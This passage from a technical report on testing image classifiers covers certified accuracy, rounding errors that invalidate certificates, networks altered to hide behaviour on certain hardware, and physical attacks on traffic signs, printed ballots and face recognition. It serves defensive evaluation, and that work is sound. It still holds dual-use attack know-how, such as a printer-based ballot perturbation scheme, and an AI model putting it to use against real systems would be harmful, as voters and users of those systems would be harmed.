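Almost a quarter of the HIGGS certificates are for wrong answers, even though nobody attacked these inputs. On ordinary data, a certificate is still some evidence that the answer is correct. On CIFAR-10, the network was right on 78% of the images with a certificate and 40% of those without. On HIGGS, the figures were 76% and 54%, where guessing would score about 50%. A certificate stops being evidence of correctness when an attacker can produce certified wrong answers.

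Certified accuracy applies to an attacker who starts from an ordinary input, drawn at random, and stays within the budget. It also assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. It doesn't show which of a deployed model's answers are correct.

### The next input and a changed population

Certified accuracy is an average over one test set. If new inputs come from the same source, the average is a fair estimate of certified accuracy on them, and with 10,000 test images the sampling error is at most about one percentage point. Each new input still needs its own certificate, because the average does not show whether the model is robust on that input.

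Certified accuracy is an average over a set of inputs, so it changes when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the parts camera has a certified accuracy of 90% in bright light and 30% in dim light. On a test set with 80% bright images, its certified accuracy is 78%. If the factory then moves most of its production to the night shift and 80% of the images are dim, the figure falls to 42%, although every certificate remains valid.

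A certificate for a single input concerns only the model and the points around that input, so it holds whatever population the input was drawn from. That population determines how many inputs get a certificate and how often the certified answer is right.

Certification results can differ widely between datasets even when the network design is the same. With one design, Murray certified 46% of the CIFAR-10 photographs at an L2 radius of 0.141 and 86% of the 62-class characters at 0.3, more than twice the radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that the standard image datasets are too narrow to predict results elsewhere.

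A radius is hard to interpret without knowing how the data are spread out. A radius of 2 might reach all the other examples in one dataset and none in another.

### Guarantees for every pair of inputs

Some Lipschitz methods aim for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the test set. An ordinary certificate is local: it concerns one input x and the points near it. A global guarantee covers every pair of inputs at once:

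$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same label, or the model abstains on at least one}$$

A global guarantee is possible only if the model abstains on inputs in a gap between the classes. Without that gap, any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary somewhere, and two images on either side of it can be arbitrarily close, so a tiny perturbation can change the label.

The parts classifier has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 5, so changing an image by an L2 norm of 0.1 can move its score by at most 0.5. If the classifier labels a part "sound" only when the score is above 0.25, labels it "cracked" only when the score is below −0.25, and abstains in between, then two images with opposite labels have scores more than 0.5 apart. The images themselves must therefore be more than 0.1 apart. This holds for every image the camera could take, including those from the night shift.

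The guarantee means that a small change to the input can't flip the model's answer to the opposite one. The change can still make the model abstain, and the original answer may be wrong. Even a model that always abstains satisfies the guarantee, so the tester still has to measure how often the model answers and how often it is right. Both figures depend on the population.

### Rounding in the certificate

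Most proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A 64-bit calculation gives 1 in either order.

Rounding can affect both the program that computes the certificate and the network itself. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for misclassified inputs inside certified radii. If the certification programs were sound, the search's success rate would be zero, apart from the small error that randomized smoothing allows.

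| Model | Certificate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits | exact formula | up to 23.2% |
| Digit network with one hidden unit | β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Digit network with 100 hidden units | integer-programming solver | 15.8% |
| Smoothed digit classifier | sampling, 0.1% error limit | up to 21.1% |

These rates overstate the practical danger, partly because they rely on ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can make a change look slightly smaller than it is. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the size of each change instead, the rates for linear classifiers fell to about 5% on random models and at most 0.16% on digits. The error in the radius can also be tiny. In one MNIST example it was in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker who can make a change as large as the radius can almost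 certainly make one slightly larger.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that still failed with 0.1 subtracted from the radius, and in one artificial case with very large inputs the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They instead calculate the radius with interval bounds, rounding outwards, and report the lower limit. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

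### Rounding in the network

A certificate computed without error can still be false for the deployed network. Murray tested this with a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. For ordinary 32-bit networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual test radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

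The result changed when the attacker could alter the network's weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 204 on the clothing images and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

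Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on certain machines. One digit classifier had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another switched between the same two accuracies on one graphics card when the number of images processed together changed from 10 to 1, because that changed the order of the additions.

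Ten configurations of eight verification programs were run on these networks. All ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision. Of the three order-dependent networks, all ten configurations caught the easiest, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest. The hardest network did not misbehave on any machine tested, but a proof would have to rule out misbehaviour under every order the machine might use.

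Both experiments assume that the network's supplier is malicious, so they matter most to someone who downloads a model and relies on a certificate to check it. For a network that its owner trained honestly, the evidence suggests that errors at 32-bit precision are far too small to matter. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification will need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. These problems are separate from the wrong answers that verification tools gave in competition.

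### What it takes to correct for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't absorb the rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the exact network's constant and subtracts the rounding separately. The corrected certificate requires, for every competing class,

$$m - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

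Here m is the margin that the deployed network computes for the input, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E_ball bounds it at every other point in the ball. The proof uses E_centre to relate the computed margin at the input to the exact one, L to bound how much the exact margin changes between the input and another point in the ball, and E_ball to relate the exact margin at that point to the computed one.

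If the margin is 0.50 and Lε is 0.30, the input passes in exact arithmetic with 0.20 to spare. The rounding terms averaged 0.08 times Lε for the 62-class characters, which would be 0.024 here, so the input would still pass. For CIFAR-10 they averaged 1.09 times Lε, or 0.327, so the input would fail.

Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment shows how much rounding actually occurs at the input, which allows smaller correction terms. The figures below are for inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

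| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Corrected for 32-bit rounding | Corrected, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by more than half because the errors grow with the L2 norm of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image's norm is about 200 times the radius Murray certified. The other losses are mostly small. The corrected program rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and certified nothing at the usual radii on the maliciously altered networks.

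The correction allows for any order of additions within a layer, which addresses part of Szász and colleagues' objection. It still assumes a known number format and standard rounding. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. The program also handles only simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

### Smaller number formats and preprocessing

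The correction makes no difference at 64 bits. The program certifies nothing at 16 bits. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits, or software that merges several steps of the network into one.

Companies often quantise a network before deployment, storing its weights as small integers to save memory. This produces a different network, and a certificate for the original doesn't automatically apply to it. Small changes to the weights can be enough to make the certificate false. For the parts classifier at an L-infinity budget of 0.09, the lowest score in the ball around image C is 0.09, which occurs at a corner of the ball. If quantisation moved each weight by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the score at that corner, the score there would be −0.007, and the certificate would be false for the quantised network.

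Jin and colleagues note that verifiers built for floating-point networks don't necessarily work on quantised ones. But integer arithmetic may be easier to verify because its rounding errors can have a fixed limit, as Szász and colleagues point out. The tester should certify the quantised network rather than the original.

Most proofs also leave out the software that prepares the image. Suppose the factory's camera stretches the contrast of each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. If the raw values run from 0.4 to 0.6, stretching multiplies a change to any pixel in between by five. A certificate for changes of 0.09 at the classifier's input then covers a change of at most 0.018 to that pixel in the raw image. Changing the darkest or brightest pixel is worse because it also shifts the others. A claim about the raw image needs a proof that includes the stretching.

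### Radii as information for attackers

An attacker can use a published radius to avoid trying changes that are too small to succeed. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that an attack that did this produced the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They recommend treating radii, and the vote shares used to compute them, as highly confidential.

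Keeping the radii secret helps only if the attacker can't compute them, and someone with a copy of the model usually can. The smaller changes still lie outside the certified balls, so the proofs hold. A company that keeps its model private can easily take the precaution of withholding the radius from ordinary users while still giving it to auditors.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues worry more about the people who rely on certificates. A company that sees the word "guarantee" may decide it needs no other protection, and they warn of "security theater". They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that a certificate could reduce security overall if it led a company to drop other checks. They base this argument on how certificates are presented, not on a study of companies that use them.

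### Forcing a model to abstain

An attacker who can't cause a wrong answer may settle for making the model abstain. In Vo and colleagues' tests on a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5, changes of L2 length 2 made the model abstain on 84 of 100 images, the highest figure. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, changes of the same size caused abstention on only 8.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies attackers who tamper with a model during training so that they can trigger abstentions later. The paper concludes that whatever takes over when the model abstains must be able to handle the full load. If the parts camera checks 6,000 parts an hour, an inspector has to look at 60 of them when it abstains on 1%, and 5,040 when it abstains on 84%.

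The paper also calls for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain, which a Lipschitz constant can provide. The five test images from the start of the report have scores between 0.30 and 2.70 away from zero, so the parts classifier answers on all of them under the abstention rule above. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can move a score by up to 0.5, so only images with scores within 0.75 of zero are vulnerable. The attacker can't reverse the answer on the two images in that range, D and E, but can force the model to abstain on both. The factory should therefore plan for an abstention rate of 40% on images like these, compared with 0% without an attack.

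## Testing rotations, patches, weather and physical objects

Shifting a page of black text by one pixel changes some pixels by the full range, and such a shift can also far exceed the customary L2 and L1 budgets. For example, if an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 pixels square) has a black left half and a white right half, moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 white pixels black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change from 1 to 0.

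| Norm | Size of the one-pixel shift | Customary budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 255/255 | 8/255 | 32 |
| L2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| L1 | 96 | 12 | 8 |

A one-pixel shift gives each pixel its neighbour's value, so the L-infinity size of the shift is the largest difference between neighbours. Even a soft edge puts the shifted picture outside a budget of eight levels if neighbouring pixels differ by nine or more. If software moves the black-and-white picture by a fraction of a pixel and blends neighbouring values, the result stays inside the L-infinity ball only for shifts of up to 1/32 of a pixel.

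A norm-ball certificate doesn't cover such a shift, but training a network against perturbations within the ball might still make it more robust in general. Several groups have tested this.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on their ImageNet photographs. Their strongest attack tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, 775 per image, and counted an error if any of them fooled the network.

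| Network | No change | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained for L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, training for the norm ball made the network much worse, mostly because of shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary network scored 89.8% and the robust one 34.1%, while with rotations alone they scored 71.0% and 72.0%. On CIFAR-10, the robust network scored three points higher than the ordinary one against the full attack, but 12 points lower on unmodified images. The training made almost no difference under shifts alone, where the robust network kept 74% of its correct answers and the ordinary network kept 71%.

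Rotating an image cuts off its corners, which could explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view and training new networks on the bordered images. Accuracy under the full attack was still 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training on rotations and shifts worked much better. For each training image, the program tried ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the worst. This raised accuracy under the full attack to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. Adding a majority vote over randomly moved copies of each input brought the best results to 98%, 82% and 56%. On ImageNet, simply adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points.

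The search method matters even more here than inside a norm ball. These are results for the same two networks under three kinds of search.

| Search | CIFAR-10, ordinary | MNIST, trained for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the angle and position, 200 steps | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| Ten random tries | 20.1% | 51.2% |
| All 775 combinations | 2.8% | 1.2% |

PGD does worse than ten random guesses. The attack can adjust only three numbers, and the loss rises and falls many times as they change, so PGD stops at the first small peak. A pixel attack can move in thousands of directions, and earlier work had found that gradient searches reliably reach a high loss there. A tester who reuses a PGD program for rotations can therefore report 81% accuracy under attack for a network whose true figure is about 1%.

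Even the full search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. It tests angles 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, positions 12 pixels apart. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network are scattered instead of forming one continuous range, so some errors probably fall between the tested points.

### Fog, snow and unfamiliar distortions

A weather test can measure how well a model performs in typical fog or in worst-case fog. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and weather, measures the typical case by applying each corruption at random. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures the worst case by using a program to search for the fog pattern or snowflakes that most harm the model's performance. In the paper's examples, faint snowflakes chosen by the program fooled networks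 more effectively than heavy random snow.

A later version of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expands the collection to 19 attacks and uses eight of them as its main benchmark. Each attack takes an image and a list of settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and the budget limits the settings instead of the pixels. PGD then searches for the worst settings. It gets stuck less easily here because it has many more settings to adjust than just an angle and a position. The benchmark's score is the network's average accuracy over the eight attacks, and the network must not have been trained on any of them.

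The table gives that average and three of the eight results. The JPEG attack alters the numbers inside a compressed image file, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture.

| Network | No attack | L-infinity 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained for L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
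| ResNet-50, trained for L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained for L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 16.1% |

The three ResNet-50 rows are the fairest comparison because the models share the same design. Norm-ball training helped against all eight attacks, but very unevenly: L2 training raised accuracy by about 40 points against the JPEG attack and by 0.3 points against Kaleidoscope. Overall, L2 training did better than L-infinity training. Both lowered ordinary accuracy by at least 20 points.

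ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network that had no adversarial training, scores almost as well as the robust ConvNeXt, even though it has no robustness in the L-infinity ball. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest average, 27.7%. A network can therefore fail the norm-ball test and still score well on these distortions relative to other networks.

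The average also overstates every network's robustness if the attacker can choose the distortion. ConvNeXt-base withstands Kaleidoscope on 2.5% of images, so it can withstand all eight attacks on at most 2.5%, far below its average of 22.3%.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that ImageNet-C scores correlated with scores on random versions of their benchmark's attacks, while results for the optimised versions looked more like norm-ball results. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore relevant to how a model handles camera images taken in bad weather, but it is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker who designs the distortion.

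### How much norm-ball training helps

Kang and colleagues varied the training budget, which shows where the benefit stops. They tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against six attacks not used in training, including an L1 attack. Their score compares a network's accuracy with that of the best networks trained against each attack, and a score of 100 means they are equally accurate.

| L-infinity training budget (levels) | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity score | Score on unseen attacks |
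|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

This is the best case for transfer. A training budget of four levels tripled the score on unseen attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points. Beyond eight levels, the network kept improving for a while against attacks inside the ball but got worse against those outside it. Picking the network with the highest L-infinity score would mean choosing the one trained at 16, which does worse than the one trained at 4 on both unseen attacks and ordinary photographs. L2 training again did better, peaking at 50.7.

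Combining training methods can improve both robustness to unseen attacks and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which alters training images to make them more varied, to L-infinity training at 4/255. Average accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone scored only 15.0% on the unseen attacks, so the norm-ball training accounted for much of the combined method's robustness.

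Another approach, purification, uses an image generator to clean each input before the classifier sees it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks mainly resist the attacks they trained on, while purification also works against unseen ones. Adversarial training did better, however, when the unseen attack stayed within the same norm and budget as in training. Purification also depends on the generator's training data. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped sharply, with or without an attack. Later results on edited faces, described below, suggest that purification's advantage on unseen attacks doesn't hold for every kind of change.

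### Stickers and posters on traffic signs

An attacker who works with physical objects can put a sticker on a sign or cover the sign with a printed poster, but can't set pixel values. The camera sees the altered sign from changing distances and angles. Such attacks have often worked in the laboratory.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

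The study's likely explanation is that commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it once. Laboratory tests usually measure the share of video frames in which the network misses the sign, but a car that remembers signs needs to detect it in only one frame. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames and the car records 60 frames on its approach. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all of them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 95%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection may be enough.

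Each combination had three runs, at 5 miles an hour in sunny weather. An attack that failed in all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 28 combinations together are evidence that attacks usually fail, but the evidence for any single combination is much weaker. The two combinations that worked also matter to anyone who drives those cars.

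### Printed ballots

The attacker in *Busting the Paper Ballot* is a compromised printing company that wants a vote-counting machine to read blank bubbles as marked. The company controls the whole ballot image, but the bubbles must look empty to voters. The study built perturbations for six models, using a loss that avoids the masked gradients described earlier, then printed 500 bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. The figures are the shares of bubbles that the models still read as blank.

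| Model | 8/255: on screen | 8/255: printed | 16/255: on screen | 16/255: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 45.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 98.4% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 84.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100% | 97.4% | 0% | 13.6% |

At 16/255, which the study describes as invisible on paper, the digital attack defeats every model completely. After printing and scanning, it fails completely against two of the models and largely fails against two more. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, so the scanned bubbles are darker and noisier than the originals, and much of the perturbation disappears. Each model also had a noise-removing network in front of it, because without one the models misread too many ordinary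 printed bubbles.

The digital results are a poor guide to the printed ones. At 8/255 on screen, CaiT looks perfectly robust and ResNet-20 has no robustness. When the bubbles are printed at 16/255, CaiT fails on most of them and ResNet-20 on only 3.8%. The printed figures also don't show what a determined printing company could achieve, because the attack did not account for the printer or the noise-removing network. The company could also test many bubbles in advance and put the most effective one on every ballot.

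A small failure rate can still decide an election. Suppose 45% of voters choose candidate A, 43% choose B and 12% leave the race blank. Every ballot has a doctored empty bubble for B that the machine misreads as filled 10% of the time, so the model's robust accuracy is 90%. B gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots and reaches 44.2%. On 10% of A's ballots, the machine detects two marks and returns the ballot. If 30% of those voters submit it anyway, A loses 1.35 points and ends with 43.65%, so B wins.

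The scheme might arouse suspicion, because the machine would return 4.5% of all ballots to voters who had marked only one bubble. A hand count of the paper ballots would also give the correct result. The six models are research models, not those in any real voting machine.

### Edited faces

A face-recognition system compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. Earlier attackers wore printed eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the photograph. Newer attacks edit the face itself, for example its age, pose or lighting. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such attack, BoundStyle. It finds the settings with which an image generator reproduces the photograph, then changes them so that the recognition network classifies the face as a different person's. The budget β limits the L2 norm of the change in these settings.

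They also asked 181 people to judge 30 pairs of photographs each. The figures below show how often a ResNet recognition network answered correctly on two sets of photographs, and how often people did on a mixture of both.

| Budget β | Network, LFW photographs | Network, VGG-Face photographs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1% | 100% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 84.0% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 72.4% | 57.3% |
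| 2 | 70.8% | 59.6% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 33.2% |

The attack is supposed to leave the person recognisable, but people answered wrongly about half the time at β = 2 and two-thirds of the time at β = 3. The network did better than people at every budget, though the comparison is loose because people and networks saw different samples of pairs and only the network had a fixed rate of false matches (1%). Still, the results at β = 3 mostly concern faces that people don't recognise either, and Shapira and colleagues describe that setting as a stress test. The drop to between 84% and 94% at β = 1 is better evidence of a weakness.

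Norm-ball training didn't help against BoundStyle's edits. Shapira and colleagues trained one network on edited faces alone and another on edited faces with L-infinity perturbations added. The two networks' accuracy against BoundStyle differed by about one point in either direction. Against DiffPrivate, an older editing attack, the added perturbations improved accuracy by up to 9.3 points. This is partly because L-infinity training teaches a network to ignore fine pixel noise, which DiffPrivate leaves along with its visible edits, while BoundStyle's changes are mostly broad and smooth.

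Purification with DiffPure showed the same split. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, DiffPure raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6. Training the network on faces edited by BoundStyle raised accuracy against that attack from 70.8% to 84.3% at β = 2 on the LFW photographs, with no loss on unedited faces. It also helped against DiffPrivate, which the network had not seen in training.

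This attacker submits a digital file, as someone might when opening a bank account online. Nobody tested the edits in front of a camera. Make-up or a turned head could imitate some of them, but a person can't become ten years younger to match an edit. Shapira and colleagues regard the digital results as an upper limit on what the same edits could achieve physically.

### Certificates for a range of angles or shifts

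A certificate that covers only one kind of change can allow much larger changes than a norm ball does. Suppose the light over the parts camera dims, so that every pixel value is multiplied by the same number k. The weighted pixels of image C add up to 2.4, so its score becomes 2.4k − 1.5, which is positive whenever k is above 0.625. This proves that the score stays positive for any dimming up to 37%. At 37%, the first pixel changes by 0.185, almost twice the L-infinity distance to the boundary. The proof covers larger changes because the dimmed images lie along a line, while the ball also contains every combination of brighter and darker pixels.

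Rotated images also depend on a single number, the angle, but there is no simple formula for a neural network's score at each angle. One solution is to test a grid of angles and prove a limit on how fast the score can change between them. Suppose the tester checks every second degree from −30° to 30°, so that no angle in the range is more than 1° from a tested one. If the score can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, the whole range is certified when every tested score is above 0.2.

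Ordinary L2 certificates can also fill the gaps, but it takes many of them. Moving the black-and-white picture by a fraction s of a pixel changes 96 values by s, an L2 length of 9.8s. A certified radius of 0.14, the smallest at which the LipNeXt networks were tested, therefore covers a movement of 0.014 pixels either way. Covering every shift of up to three pixels left or right takes about 210 certificates, which must all be for the same label. Including vertical shifts and rotations multiplies that number.

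Randomized smoothing can rotate the image by random angles instead of adding random noise to its pixels. The radius formula from the section on certificates then gives a result in degrees. With a standard deviation of 10° and 99% of the votes for one label, the certified range is 10° × 2.33, or about 23° in either direction. The formula assumes that rotating a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives exactly the same image as rotating it by 15°. This isn't true on a pixel grid, because each rotation blurs the picture slightly by blending neighbouring pixels, so a valid proof has to allow for the difference.

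A certificate for rotations up to 30° does not cover a rotation of 31° or a rotated sign in dimmer light. It also does not cover a sign tilted away from the camera, because tilting changes the sign's shape in the image instead of rotating it. For face edits, Shapira and colleagues suggest smoothing over a generator's settings as future work, but the resulting proof would cover only faces the generator can produce.

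### Certificates for patches

A patch attack can change pixels in one small area by any amount, so an L-infinity budget is not a useful way to bound it. A certificate against patch attacks can instead rely on the patch covering only a small part of the image.

In one such method, the classifier predicts a label from each vertical strip of the image separately, and each prediction counts as a vote. An image 32 pixels wide, with a 4-pixel-wide strip starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge, gives 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, each of those votes moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2, so the patch can reduce the lead by at most 16. If the vote is 25 to 7, the lead is 18, and no patch of that width can change the result, regardless of its content or position. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in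 a tie, so the method does not certify it.

The general condition, for a patch m pixels wide and strips b pixels wide, is

$$\text{lead} > 2\,(m + b - 1)$$

Even a unanimous vote, with a lead of 32, can certify an image only against a patch at most 12 pixels wide. The patch can be as tall as the image, since each strip covers the full height. Two separate patches, each 5 pixels wide, can touch 16 strips and reduce the lead by 32, so the method can't certify any image against them. Narrow strips also make classification harder, because each contains only part of the object.

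The proof applies only when every pixel outside the patch stays the same. An attacker who edits an image file can meet that condition, but a real sticker is captured in a new photograph, with different light, distance and camera noise. The certificate therefore guarantees that a sticker can't change the answer for a particular photograph, but not that the car will classify the sign correctly on its next approach.

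### Putting together a test suite

The tester draws the list of tests from the threat model. For each change that an attacker or the surroundings could cause, the tester writes down a measurable limit and picks a suitable search method. The list for a full-size version of the parts camera might look like this.

| Change | Cause | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part lies crooked or off-centre | conveyor belt | 5° and 3 pixels | every combination on a fine grid |
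| Dim light, dust, blur | factory | range recorded over a year | random samples, then a search for the worst case |
| Sticker or paint on the part | supplier | one area, 5 pixels wide | patch attack at every position, or a patch certificate |
| Touched-up crack | supplier | whatever an inspector would miss | real altered parts, photographed on the belt |
| Edited image file | intruder in the network | any change | no robustness test helps; protect the file |

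Each test needs to cover several perturbation strengths. Kang and colleagues show a network that seems to resist warped images at small strengths but fails badly at larger ones. Testing physical changes requires physical trials with the complete system, because the car's memory and the ballot printer both changed the result by more than most defences do.

The report should give each result separately, along with the share of inputs that pass every test. That share measures how well the model holds up against an attacker who can choose among the changes. If a model scores 90% on each of three tests, the share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

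It also helps to keep one or two kinds of change out of training and tuning, as Kaufmann and colleagues require. Performance on these is the best available hint of how the model will handle unanticipated changes, but it is limited evidence because robustness to one attack doesn't always transfer to another. Training against one face-editing attack helped with another, while training on L-infinity perturbations barely improved robustness to Kaleidoscope.

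A model that passes every test on the list may still fail when two of the listed changes are combined. Engstrom and colleagues found that the damage from rotations and from L-infinity perturbations roughly adds up when an attacker uses both. Image C shows that a combination can cause an error even when each change is certified separately. With the light alone dimmed by 30%, its score is 0.18, and the proof above covers every smaller dimming. With only dust that makes the third pixel completely black, its score is 0.3, the lowest that any value of that pixel can give. Both certificates are valid, but with the dust and the dimming together, the score is 0.7 × 1.8 − 1.5 = −0.24, and the classifier labels a sound part "cracked".

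The tester can add that combination to the list, but ten kinds of change make 45 pairs and 120 triples, each with its own range of strengths. A certificate for all ten at once would cover those combinations but not an eleventh kind of change, because a proof has to start from a definition of the images it covers.

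## Stating a robustness claim and judging a pass mark

Suppose a software company sells a full-size version of the parts classifier and describes it as "70% robust". The factory can't check this claim, because several different results could be described that way. In the company's test of 1,000 images, the model might have labeled 800 correctly before the attack and 560 during it. Robust accuracy under that attack is then 56%, but dividing 560 by 800 gives 70%. The company could also reach 70% by counting every image with a certificate, including those the model labels wrongly. In Murray's tests on physics data, that way of counting added 20 percentage points.

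### A claim that someone can check

If the 70% really is accuracy under attack, the company could write:

> Version 3.2 of the model, running with 8-bit weights on the factory's camera computer, labeled 930 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 700 under attack. The company drew the images at random from those taken on line 2 in September 2026, one per part. It left out 50 more that two inspectors could not label. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255 (L-infinity) in the raw image, before contrast stretching. It combined PGD (200 steps, five restarts) with a gradient-free search, and an image counted as wrong if either method found an error. The sampling error for accuracy under attack is ±2.8 points at 95% confidence. A stronger attack could lower that accuracy by an unknown amount.

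A robustness claim should state the model's number format, because a test of the 32-bit model doesn't cover the 8-bit version. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that lower precision amplifies errors and makes a model less robust.

Leaving out the 50 images that people can't read is reasonable, but it can affect the result. Over the full sample, the pass rate would be between 66.7% (700 / 1,050), if the model failed on all 50, and 71.4% (750 / 1,050), if it passed on all of them. A reader can work out this range if they know how many images were excluded.

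For a certificate, the company would replace the attack description with the name and version of the certification program, the kind of guarantee, any permitted error rate, and the share of images on which the model abstains.

A full statement also lets readers check whether two results are comparable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal proofs, allows testers to compare the stability of networks only if the networks perform the same task and the tests check the same objective over the same set of inputs. A competitor's 75% at a budget of 2 levels therefore can't be ranked above 70% at 4.

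### Sampling error

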